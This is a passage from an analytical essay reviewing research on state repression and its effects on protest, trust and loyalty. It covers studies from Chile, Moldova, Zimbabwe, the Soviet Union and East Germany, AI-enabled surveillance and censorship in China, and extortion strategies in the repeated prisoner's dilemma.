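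These results resemble a threshold effect based on severity rather than the number of operations. Unlike in the Israeli results, it made little difference whether police singled people out. Firing rubber bullets into crowds and beating particular people were both associated with fewer protests over a week.

This evidence doesn't come from a natural experiment, and police may have used tear gas where they expected the protests to continue. The complaints also leave out victims who never came forward. In mid-November, Chile's main parties agreed to hold a referendum on a new constitution, which may have persuaded some people to stop protesting. Castro counted protests but didn't measure their size, so a city where one huge march replaced five small ones would look calmer. Even the harsh tactics didn't end the movement, which lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic reached Chile in March 2020.

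### What people hear about a crackdown

People who weren't at a protest usually learn about the violence from the news, which governments can influence. Pop-Eleches and Way (2021), in *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent*, studied how much this matters in Moldova. In April 2009, police cracked down on protesters who accused the ruling Communist Party of rigging an election. A survey happened to cover the same people before and after the crackdown. Pop-Eleches and Way combined it with data on where repression took place and where people could watch independent television.

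Where people could watch it, repression made them more likely to reject the government's account and support the opposition, and slightly more willing to protest. Where they couldn't, repression was associated with more support for the ruling party and less willingness to protest. Pop-Eleches and Way found a similar pattern in surveys from 134 countries between 2004 and 2016.

Places with independent television probably differed from other places in other ways too. For example, their residents may have been more likely to live in cities or better connected to the opposition. Interviewing the same people twice removes differences that existed before the crackdown, but city dwellers might have reacted more angrily to police violence even without independent news.

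If the result is right, censorship both hides a crackdown and lets the government describe the victims as rioters, so that people who would have been outraged approve of the police instead. This would help explain why Zhukov generally found higher thresholds in countries where people could discuss politics freely. A ruler could then use censorship to change the effect of repression without getting better at choosing whom to punish.

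Moldova's government had much of this control and still lost power. Most of the population could watch channels that promoted the ruling Communists, and television was the most important source of information for 90.3% of rural residents, according to Open Society Foundations (2009). IREX's *Media Sustainability Index* (2010) reports that the Communists won 48 seats in the early election that followed, while the opposition won 53.

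## Effects on individuals, at once and across generations

Researchers have to study individuals and families to learn whether people stayed home from protests out of fear and what they later told their children, because protest counts record neither.

### Fear and anger in Zimbabwe

Young (2019), in *The Psychology of State Repression*, tested the effect of fear on 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the ruling party has used violence against its opponents since independence in 1980. Some participants, chosen at random, did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, while the rest did a neutral one. The frightened participants said they were less willing to dissent in hypothetical situations and dissented less on a behavioral measure. Young describes both reductions as large. Fear also made people more averse to risk and more pessimistic in the estimates they would use to decide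 whether to dissent.

The exercise contained no news about the police, so participants had no more reason than before to expect punishment. But fear can cause someone to meet the compliance condition, (p1 − p0) × S > b. Suppose b is 20, S is 100 and someone thinks resisting raises the chance of punishment by 0.15. That person resists, because 15 is less than 20. If fear alone raises the estimate to 0.25, the same person complies, even though the government hasn't arrested anyone else.

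Mild fear in an interview is a poor proxy for what people feel when soldiers are on their street. The fear felt in the interview probably fades within hours, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The experiment also can't show whether a real crackdown would cause only fear.

Evidence from a 2018 crackdown in Zimbabwe suggests that repression can make people more willing to protest. Between July and November, researchers interviewed more than 200 mostly urban Zimbabweans up to five times over WhatsApp. Two days after the presidential election that July, the military opened fire on protesters and bystanders, killing seven people. The share of respondents reporting intimidation in their community rose from about 23% to 38%. When opposition supporters and people without a party learned of repression in their own community, their willingness to protest rose by 0.54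 points on a four-point scale. Those who had encountered neither repression nor dissent averaged 0.75, slightly below "a little bit likely." People exposed to repression were also angrier and felt a little warmer toward the opposition.

The researchers could no longer detect this increase in the next round of interviews, two to four weeks later. They asked only about intentions, because questions about actual protests could have put respondents in danger. People who are getting more involved in politics may also hear about more beatings, which could explain part of the increase. The government stayed in power and kept repressing its opponents.

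The experiment and the interviews are compatible if repression causes both fear and anger, which push people in opposite directions. For *The Psychology of Repression and Dissent in Autocracy*, a doctoral dissertation, Young worked with an opposition party that tested angry campaign messages against enthusiastic ones in phone chat groups. The angry messages led to more pro-opposition participation in the groups, and some evidence suggested that they worked best in places with a history of violence. In surveys and experiments in Russia between 2021 and 2023, the political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld found that anger at repression made people less afraid of risk and more willing to act, according to Stanford's *The Transformative Power of Anger Under Authoritarian Repression*.

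*Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action* (2026) reports similar results from Britain, a much freer country, in a survey of 1,375 subscribers to the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. Subscribers who had experienced repression were more willing to break rules in future protests, seemingly in part because they were less afraid. But activists scared off by an arrest may have left the mailing list, so the survey probably understates how effective repression is.

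A ruler would presumably want people to be afraid but not angry. A vague, constant threat might achieve that better than beatings in the street, but these studies didn't compare the two.

### Effort that people withhold

Rulers also want things from people who don't intend to protest. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the amount up to the agent.

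| Minimum available to the principal | Average gift without the minimum | Average gift with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 cut the average gift in half. If agents were purely selfish, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so the principal would always gain by imposing one. A minimum of 20 made little difference to the average gift, because the higher floor made up for most of the lost goodwill. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 than when their own principal did.

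In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Falk concluded, "If there has to be supervision, it should be done properly." The release repeats a story from HP cofounder David Packard, who worked for General Electric in the 1930s. The company guarded its tools and parts closely, and many employees responded to the distrust by taking them whenever they could.

Later experiments qualify the result. *Hidden Costs of Control* reports three repetitions of the game with the lower minimums and 364 participants. The hidden costs were mostly small, and the results largely conflicted with the original ones. The published version added a fourth repetition and found that the hidden costs were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. However, the participants' answers about their motivation in imaginary workplaces resembled those in the original study. People may expect to resent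 control more than they do when points are at stake. Other experiments found smaller costs when the minimum didn't single out one agent or when it protected something the principal already owned.

The game is also only loosely related to coercion, because the principal removes the agent's lowest options, which is closer to brute force than to a threat, and nobody gets hurt. The game mainly measures how people respond to distrust. The earlier port example assumed that fear would cut output by 30%. The original experiment would make a loss that large plausible where the system could enforce only a low minimum, but the repetitions suggest the loss could easily be much smaller.

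*Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2023) uses more than 100 million personnel records to compare Red Army soldiers in the Second World War who came from places that had suffered different amounts of repression under Stalin before the war. Soldiers from more repressed places were less likely to shirk and more likely to fight until death, but they received fewer decorations for bravery. Officers can punish soldiers for running away, but they can't order brave acts they haven't thought of, so this is the pattern we'd expect if repression produced obedience at the expense of initiative.

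Medals are an imperfect measure of initiative because officers decide who gets them. Officers may have passed over men from regions they distrusted, or sent those men to units where bravery went unnoticed. Either would explain why these men won fewer medals, but not why they shirked less.

### Deportation and the grandchildren of its victims

In the 1940s, Stalin's security services fought a nationalist insurgency in western Ukraine by deporting more than 250,000 people to Siberia. *The Political Legacy of Violence* (Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov, 2017) found that communities that suffered more deportation are now less likely to vote for "pro-Russian" parties. But the security services probably deported more people from places where hostility to Moscow was strongest, and those places might vote the same way today even without the deportations.

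Rozenas and Schutte's team used two statistical strategies to deal with this. Zhukov and Talibova (2018), in *Stalin's terror and the long-term political effects of mass repression*, used the layout of Soviet railroads and the distance to prison camps. It was easier to send people to the camps from some places than from others, so part of the variation in repression came from transport and was unrelated to local politics. They found lower turnout in more repressed communities in Russian elections from 2003 to 2012 and Ukrainian elections from 2004 to 2014.

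This method works only if railroads affect today's turnout in no other way, which is hard to guarantee because railroads also brought factories and newcomers. Low turnout is also ambiguous, since it could mean that people are afraid, dislike every party, or think voting is pointless. A ruler who only wanted quiet might be satisfied with any of these.

In May 1944, the Soviet government deported the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority in Crimea, to Central Asia. It deported them as a group rather than picking out the most disloyal communities, and many died of hunger and disease on the way. All the families were therefore targeted, but some suffered more than others. Lupu and Peisakhin (2017), in *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, surveyed several generations of these families. Descendants of people who had suffered more identified more strongly as Crimean Tatars, supported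 Crimean Tatar leaders more, were more hostile to Russia and took part in politics more. They were not more religiously radical.

Lupu later wrote that these identities are extremely persistent in families, even across three generations. The higher participation contrasts with the low turnout that Zhukov and Talibova found, possibly because the Crimean Tatars had their own leaders to support, while a Russian town with many victims of Stalin had no party that represented it.

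The survey relies on what families remember. A family that cares a great deal about being Crimean Tatar may keep retelling its stories of 1944, or exaggerate them, which would produce the same correlation even if suffering had no effect. Families in which everyone died have no descendants to interview, so the worst cases are missing.

Migration causes a similar problem. Many Crimean Tatars left after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and anyone who interviews only those who stayed will miss them. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess because, according to *Memory of Forced Displacements in the Discourse and Coping Strategies*, people used memories of earlier displacements to justify both leaving and staying. Those who stayed also had good reason to hide their hostility to Russia from an interviewer.

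### Stasi informers

Surveillance can do lasting damage without mass killing. By 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 189,000 informers, more than one for every hundred people. They reported on colleagues, neighbors and friends.

Places with many informers may have had more dissidents in the first place, or more factories that the state wanted to protect. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of administrative district borders. Each district's Stasi office had some freedom to decide how heavily to recruit, so these counties could have very different numbers of informers even if their people and industries were similar.

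Lichter and colleagues found that more spying led to lower trust in other people and in institutions, and that the effect persisted long after Germany reunified. They also found lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. A 2015 version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, also reported fewer patents per person. To illustrate the effect on trust with invented numbers, suppose one county had 12 informers per thousand residents and its neighbor across the border had 8. Years later, 30% of people in the first county say that most people can be trusted, compared with 34% in the second. If spying is the only relevant difference, each additional informer per thousand residents lowered trust by one percentage point.

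The comparison would be misleading if something else changed at the border. Some of the old district borders are now state borders, so decisions by different state governments since 1990 could explain part of the gap. The 2015 version therefore also estimated the economic costs with a method that removes permanent differences between counties.

Migration is harder to account for. In a 2016 version of the study, Lichter and colleagues found that places with more informers lost more people in the 1990s and 2000s. This loss is a harm of surveillance, but it also changes who remains. If ambitious and trusting people were the first to leave, a county's remaining residents would be poorer and more suspicious on average, even if spying had changed nobody's character or career. Following the same people after they move solves part of the problem, but it misses the more than 300,000 East Germans who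 left in 1989, before researchers began surveying the East.

The link to income is plausible, though nobody has established exactly how it works. Starting a business means trusting partners, lenders and employees, and people who learned after 1990 that a friend had informed on them had reason to be careful about whom they trusted. Digital surveillance might do less of this damage, because being watched by a camera doesn't involve betrayal by a friend.

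### Obedience while the threat lasts

The clearest effects of surveillance in East Germany and deportations from western Ukraine appeared after the states responsible were gone. To learn whether repression makes people loyal, we also need to know how the same communities behaved while those states could still punish them.

In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) studied the famine of 1932–34 in Soviet Ukraine, in which more than three million people starved as a result of Stalin's agricultural policy and collective punishment. Using data on eight decades of local political behavior, they found that communities hit by the famine behaved more loyally toward Moscow than others when Moscow could credibly threaten retribution, but showed more opposition when that threat faded.

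The compliance condition can produce this reversal if the famine raised both b, the gain from resisting, by giving people a grievance, and the penalty they expected, by convincing them that the state would carry out its threats. In the table, the expected penalty is (p1 − p0) × S, and the numbers are invented.

| Village | Gain from resisting | Expected penalty, strong state | Expected penalty, weak state |
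|---|---|---|---|
| Hit by the famine | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Spared | 20 | 25 | 10 |

Under a strong state, both villages obey, but obeying beats resisting by 20 in the village hit by the famine and by only 5 in the spared village. A small protest movement that added 10 to the gain from resisting would lead the spared village to resist, while the other would still obey. Under a weak state, both villages resist, and the village hit by the famine has twice as much reason to.

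Death rates in the famine were higher where more ethnic Ukrainians lived, even among districts of the same province, and these places might have opposed Moscow later without any famine. Russia Matters' *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, a summary of a talk on the study, explains that Rozenas and Zhukov used the weather to separate the famine's effect from these existing differences. Bad weather hurt harvests more in some places than in others, which affected how many people starved there, but it did not depend on anyone's politics. This method works only if the weather in those years had no separate effect on loyalty, for example by changing where the state later sent police or aid.

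The dead may also have differed from the survivors. Imagine a village of 1,000 people, 300 defiant and 700 cautious. Half of the defiant people and a tenth of the cautious ones would join a protest, 22% of the village in all. If the famine kills 150 defiant people and 50 cautious ones, only 17.5% of the survivors would join. The village would look more obedient even though no survivor had changed. The Soviet government also resettled some of the emptied villages with families from Russia and Belarus, which could have had a similar effect.

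But neither explanation easily accounts for the reversal. If the famine had only removed defiant people or brought in loyal ones, the affected communities should have remained less rebellious after Moscow weakened. Ethnic differences could explain the later opposition but not the earlier obedience. The reversal is therefore better evidence than a difference in a single period would be. A skeptic could still combine the two explanations, or argue that Moscow's closer policing of the affected areas, rather than memories of the famine, kept people quiet.

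Obedience under a credible threat is thus a poor guide to loyalty. While the threat lasts, a ruler who looks only at behavior might conclude that the famine villages are the most loyal in the country, a severe form of the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who then relaxed the threat would face survivors, and perhaps their grandchildren, who had an additional reason to resist.

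## Surveillance and AI in the hands of states

Behavior may be a poor guide to loyalty, but governments are getting much better at observing it. Many use AI to match faces, search phones and read messages. Researchers have documented this use in detail, but they have far less evidence on whether it makes people obey.

### What states use

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) score countries on digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in China and Russia but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big reason, because only a few repressive states used it much in 2021 and it has since become affordable for governments with less capacity. The scores can't confirm this,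 because they also count repression that doesn't require AI, such as internet shutdowns.

*The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), by the British campaign group Privacy International, covers facial recognition at protests, phone extraction (copying the data from a seized phone) used against journalists and migrants, spyware in countries as different as Poland, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, and the monitoring of social media.

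*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how governments or their suppliers built and ran six systems. Moscow's metro introduced one of these, Sfera, so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them before big holidays, when they had no protest planned. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and the private American company Flock Safety has license-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, after audits found bias.

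The 141 detentions are good evidence that Moscow's police use the system against protesters, but they don't show how many other people stayed home because of it, which could be thousands or almost nobody.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China offers better evidence on effects because its police buy much of their equipment through contracts that researchers can read. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that public security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. The researchers matched the contracts to 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports.

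Police buy more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) was one standard deviation higher, AI purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Because of this, a simple comparison between prefectures would not show how the technology affects unrest.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by asking whether weather that usually leads to unrest has less effect where the police already own more AI. They began with 18 daily weather measures, including thunder, rainfall and visibility. They also noted whether there was unrest anywhere else in China on the same day, because on most days nobody is ready to protest, whatever the weather. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure that drops variables that don't help predict the outcome, to select the best predictors of local unrest. One of the strongest was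 thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

The researchers then estimated this equation for each prefecture and quarter:

unrest = β1 × A + β2 × W + β3 × (W × A) + other factors

*A* is the amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, and *W* is how conducive the weather was to unrest. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The other factors include permanent differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country.

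They estimated β2 at 0.92 and β3 at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-unit rise in W therefore increases unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, it increases unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. When they measured facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together, the effect of the weather fell by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the ability of police to identify people matters.

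The weather was outside anyone's control, but police chose how much AI to buy, and prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not weaken the effect of the weather, so a general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. Neither past unrest nor the career incentives of local politicians made a difference, and the result barely changed when they accounted for police hiring. They could not rule out the effects of everything else police might have acquired along with the software, such as better informers.

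Another reason for caution is that the main estimate of β3 is only just distinguishable from zero, though it is clearer in versions that account for population. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few prefectures must have had most of the unrest and could account for the result. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott something, but the results were similar for each type.

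In the version with cameras, prefectures with more equipment also had more unrest in average weather, probably because they bought it in response to unrest. The equipment is associated with less unrest overall only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more conducive to unrest than average. The study is therefore stronger evidence that police AI dampens surges of unrest than that it reduces unrest in general. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, at least not yet.

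Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new hires had desk jobs. This could matter a great deal to a ruler who worries that the police won't obey. In the two years after an AI company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have and became three times as likely to start exporting. So repression in one Chinese city may help another government buy the same tools.

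The political scientist Xu Xu found in experiments that both digital and in-person surveillance discourage political participation, according to a talk summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). A national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 explosion in Tianjin had similar results. Xu argues that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because it is unintrusive.

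### Whether surveillance replaces violence

A government that knows who its opponents are might need less violence, as both Kalyvas and Zhukov predict, but it might also give its citizens less. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators give benefits to everyone partly because they don't know whom to arrest. Suppose that 1,000 people in a county are discontented and ten of them would organize a protest. A government that can't tell them apart might spend 100 on each to keep them quiet, or 100,000 in all. If it can identify the ten and jail them at a cost of 2,000 each, it saves 80,000. The port system in the earlier example similarly switched from bonuses to threats when monitoring became cheap.

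Xu tested this with China's Golden Shield Project, a police network that connects population databases to ID scanners in hotels, stations and internet cafés. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, a method called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if security spending rose by 30% in the early group and 20% in the late group, the extra ten percentage points would be the project's estimated effect. The estimate is valid only if spending in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the project.

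Public security spending rose 11.6% more in the early group. A second method, which accounts for the previous year's spending, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the early group. The shortfall across welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so local governments had not simply moved money from those budgets into security.

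A later phase added street cameras, which the government tested in about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. The average county had 0.13 political prisoners a year, and the cameras added about 0.1. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are much more common. But by 2017, pilot counties had no more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for the ruler, and the data can't distinguish them.

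The evidence on prisoners is stronger than the evidence on spending. Security budgets may include the cost of running the surveillance equipment, which is not in itself repression. Xu also identified the early group from awards the central government gave police for excellent work, and unusually ambitious police might have spent more anyway. But the pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across the provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which counties the government chose.

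Xu's results show arrests replacing benefits, but not whether arrests also replaced killings, because the study didn't measure how violent the police were. Gohdes (2020) looks at violence more directly in *Repression Technology*, and argues that governments that leave the internet on can read what people say to each other and use the information to choose their targets. This is most useful in areas they don't fully control. Cutting access makes it harder for the opposition to organize, but the government then knows less about whom to attack, and untargeted repression increases.

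Gohdes's later book, *Repression in the Digital Age*, develops this argument with detailed data on the Syrian conflict, evidence from Iran and a global comparison of internet outages. According to a review on the blog abuaardvark, autocrats may shut down the internet when protests grow too large, partly to stop news of protests or killings from spreading.

This last motive makes the evidence harder to interpret. A government that has already decided to shoot into crowds has reason to cut the internet first, as Iran did in January 2026. That decision would then cause both the outage and the untargeted violence, and leaving the internet on would not have saved anyone. Gohdes's explanation may still be right for areas where the security forces depend on intercepted messages. Under either explanation, a state with good surveillance can return to indiscriminate violence when it feels threatened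 enough.

In Xinjiang, a region of western China, mass surveillance and mass detention grew together. Outside estimates suggest that China held a million or more people in camps there from 2017 onward, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims. Sania and colleagues describe a system that police used, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined biometric, medical, location and electricity or other utility records with people's digital communications and data on used cars. Officials could record that someone had donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Cameras that fed the system ran algorithms meant to detect Uyghurs.

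The government treated ordinary religious practice, and even facial expressions, as signs of danger, although it had enough information about individuals to be very selective. Sania and colleagues report that the system gathered its data with advanced computer vision, but simple rules determined whom the police detained. Much of this repression was therefore indiscriminate. Rulers with good information punish selectively only if they want to punish particular acts.

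Xinjiang shows that surveillance and camps are compatible, but not that surveillance caused the camps, because the same government decided on both. Uyghurs could do little to make themselves safe because they couldn't know which everyday acts would count against them. That is a weakness if the aim was coercion, but detention is also brute force, since it confines people whatever they believe.

### What frightened people leave out

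A system that learns from people's words has a harder task than one that matches faces, because people can choose their words. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed users of Chinese social media, and 90.4% of 523 respondents said they censored themselves at least a little. Their reasons included avoiding account suspensions and police summonses. This self-censorship leaves a censor's software with few examples of what people would say if they were less afraid.

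The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem." *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) reports that Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Yang found that censorship AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially in a political crisis, when the government needs it most. Adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy.

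Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users wouldn't. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer societies for accurate data. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is more skeptical, because people inside China use coded language that may not appear on Western platforms. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, cites studies that found the technique does not make up for the biased data. Both can be right if foreign posts improve the software without making it as accurate as it would be in a country without repression.

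The distortion also affects AI that nobody designed for censorship. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained two sets of *word embeddings*, which represent words as lists of numbers based on how people use them. The set trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, linked democracy, freedom and collective action to very different adjectives than the set trained on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia did.

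Yang's finding may matter less now than it did in 2023. Large language models learn from text written all over the world, so they have probably already seen much of what Yang added from Twitter, and they are better at interpreting puns and euphemisms. They still can't learn from opinions that nobody has expressed, and they will misread new coded phrases at first. The data problem also applies mainly to inferring what people think. It does little to stop police from recognizing a known activist on a train platform, whatever the activist writes online.

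Law says Chinese platforms still need people to check difficult cases. Leaked documents on the surveillance technology China exports describe a similar arrangement, in which AI flags suspicious internet users and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the overall cost of control. A Taiwanese defense institute estimated that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

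### Missed threats and wrongly flagged people

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) center their argument against the idea of a perfect police state on the sensitivity setting in those leaked documents. Any system that scores people for risk needs a cutoff. A low cutoff catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one spares the innocent but misses real threats. They call this the "calibration dilemma" and think it persists however good AI becomes, because opponents are rare, people adapt, and officials distort the data to please their superiors.

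Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 protest organizers, and a classifier is 99% accurate both for organizers and for everyone else. It would flag 990 organizers and 99,990 people who are not organizers, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

An organizer is still 99 times as likely to be flagged by this system as anyone else (99% against 1%). The compliance condition depends on this difference in risk, not on how many flags are right. The table shows three possible cutoffs for such a system. The last column shows how severe the punishment must be to deter someone who gains 20 from organizing, if the government punishes everyone it flags.

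| Cutoff | Organizers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right | Severity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 99.9% of organizers, 5% of others) | 999 | 499,950 | 0.2% | above about 21 |
| Middle (99% and 1%) | 990 | 99,990 | 1% | above about 20 |
| High (70% and 0.01%) | 700 | about 1,000 | 41% | above about 29 |

Deterrence works at every cutoff and requires only a moderate increase in severity at the highest one. A government that mainly wants to deter people can therefore choose a high cutoff and spare nearly all innocent people. The dilemma is much worse for a government that wants to catch committed organizers whom no threat will deter, because the high cutoff misses 300 of them.

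The result also depends on the government being able to punish everyone it flags. If it has only 1,000 prison places and fills them at random from the flagged people, the middle cutoff gives an organizer less than a 1% chance of prison, so the punishment needs a severity of more than 2,000. With the high cutoff and the same 1,000 places, it needs a severity of only about 49. Low accuracy is a serious problem when the government can punish only a few of the people it flags, and less of one when a computer can punish 100,000 people at once, for example by blocking them from buying train tickets.

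China has already used a penalty of this kind. Its Health Code app gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic, and a red code could keep them at home. In 2022, when depositors in Henan Province tried to travel to protest over a scandal at rural banks, local officials reportedly turned their codes red.

Penalties that are easy to impose still cause anger. If each of the 99,990 innocent people punished at the middle cutoff has four close relatives, up to half a million people have a grievance, or 5% of the country. Since 99% of the people punished are innocent, the punishment may also look random to their neighbors. Deterrence would then fail, even though a guilty person is 99 times as likely to be punished as an innocent one.

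Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, because greater accuracy can make a very large difference. If the classifier in the example were 99.99% accurate on both groups, it would flag about 1,000 organizers and 1,000 innocent people, so half of its flags would be right. Adding a second check to the original classifier would do almost as well if the check were 99% accurate and made unrelated mistakes. But real checks often make the same mistakes, because both systems will probably flag an innocent person who resembles an organizer. How accurate a system can be depends on how much organizers' recorded behavior differs from other people's.

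Human review also need not be a major obstacle. Spending an hour on each of the roughly 101,000 flags would take about 50 full-time employees a year, which a country of 10 million could easily afford. If the system scanned everyone daily and flagged new people each time, review would take more than 18,000 employees. Reviewers may also check very little. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds on each target recommended in Gaza by Lavender, a military system for identifying militants, and checked only whether the target was male.

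AI is much more useful when the police have already narrowed the search. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that it can identify known individuals and sort leads for human investigators. If all 1,000 organizers were in a crowd of 10,000 people, the 99% accurate classifier would flag 990 organizers and 90 others, so 92% of its flags would be right. This may be why much of the documented use involves protests and watch lists, and it is compatible with the fall in unrest that Beraja and colleagues found.

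People also change their behavior in response to surveillance. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. During the White Paper protests of November 2022, Chinese demonstrators held up blank sheets, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. The government abandoned most of its pandemic restrictions on December 7, but also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tighter and looser control "threshold whiplash." The protests may have contributed to the reversal, but the economy was also under strain, so the episode is weak evidence that wrongly flagged people forced the government to retreat.

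Anastasopoulos and Lian think much of AI's power comes from a "panopticon bluff," in which people obey because they believe the state sees more than it does. The bluff can work for a time, since compliance depends on what people believe, but it may wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that surveillance makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and revise their estimates of the risk.

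After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Many women kept breaking it. The cameras also didn't prevent the much larger protests that ended in the killings of January 2026.

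## Extortion by learning programs in repeated games

Governments chose how to use the surveillance systems described above, so those cases provide little evidence about what an AI system would choose by itself. Researchers have studied that question with programs that learn to play simple games for points. The most common game is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the usual points, with the first player's listed first.

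| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. Over many rounds, each player can base its next move on the other's last one. One well-known strategy, *tit-for-tat*, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

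### How one player can fix the split

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that some simple strategies can force an unfair split in the repeated game, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. An *extortion strategy* makes cooperation the other player's best reply while the extorter takes the larger share of the gains. The table shows one of their examples, which bases each move only on the previous round.

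| Last round (extorter, partner) | Points | Chance that extorter cooperates next | Change from extorter's last move | (Extorter's points − 1) − 3 × (partner's points − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. After both players cooperate, for example, the extorter goes from 1 to an average of 22/26, a change of −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column is always 26 times the fourth, so it must average zero too. Whatever the partner does, then,

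extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

Press and Dyson derived this from the determinant of a matrix, but the result is the same. Here is what it means for three kinds of partner:

| Partner cooperates | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner earns the most by always cooperating, but every point this adds to the partner's average adds three to the extorter's. The extorter can also set a factor higher than 3. As the factor grows, the extorter's best average approaches a limit of 4.33 and the partner's falls toward 1, at which point the partner has no reason to cooperate.

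The strategy meets the compliance condition, though its assurance is fairly weak. After a round in which the extorter cooperated, it defects 50% of the time if its partner defected and 15% of the time if its partner cooperated. I think this is coercion, because the extorter gets cooperation by punishing defection, and the partner ends up with far less than the 3 points that two fair players would each get. It could also be called a lopsided bargain, since the partner still gets nearly twice as much as it would from mutual defection.

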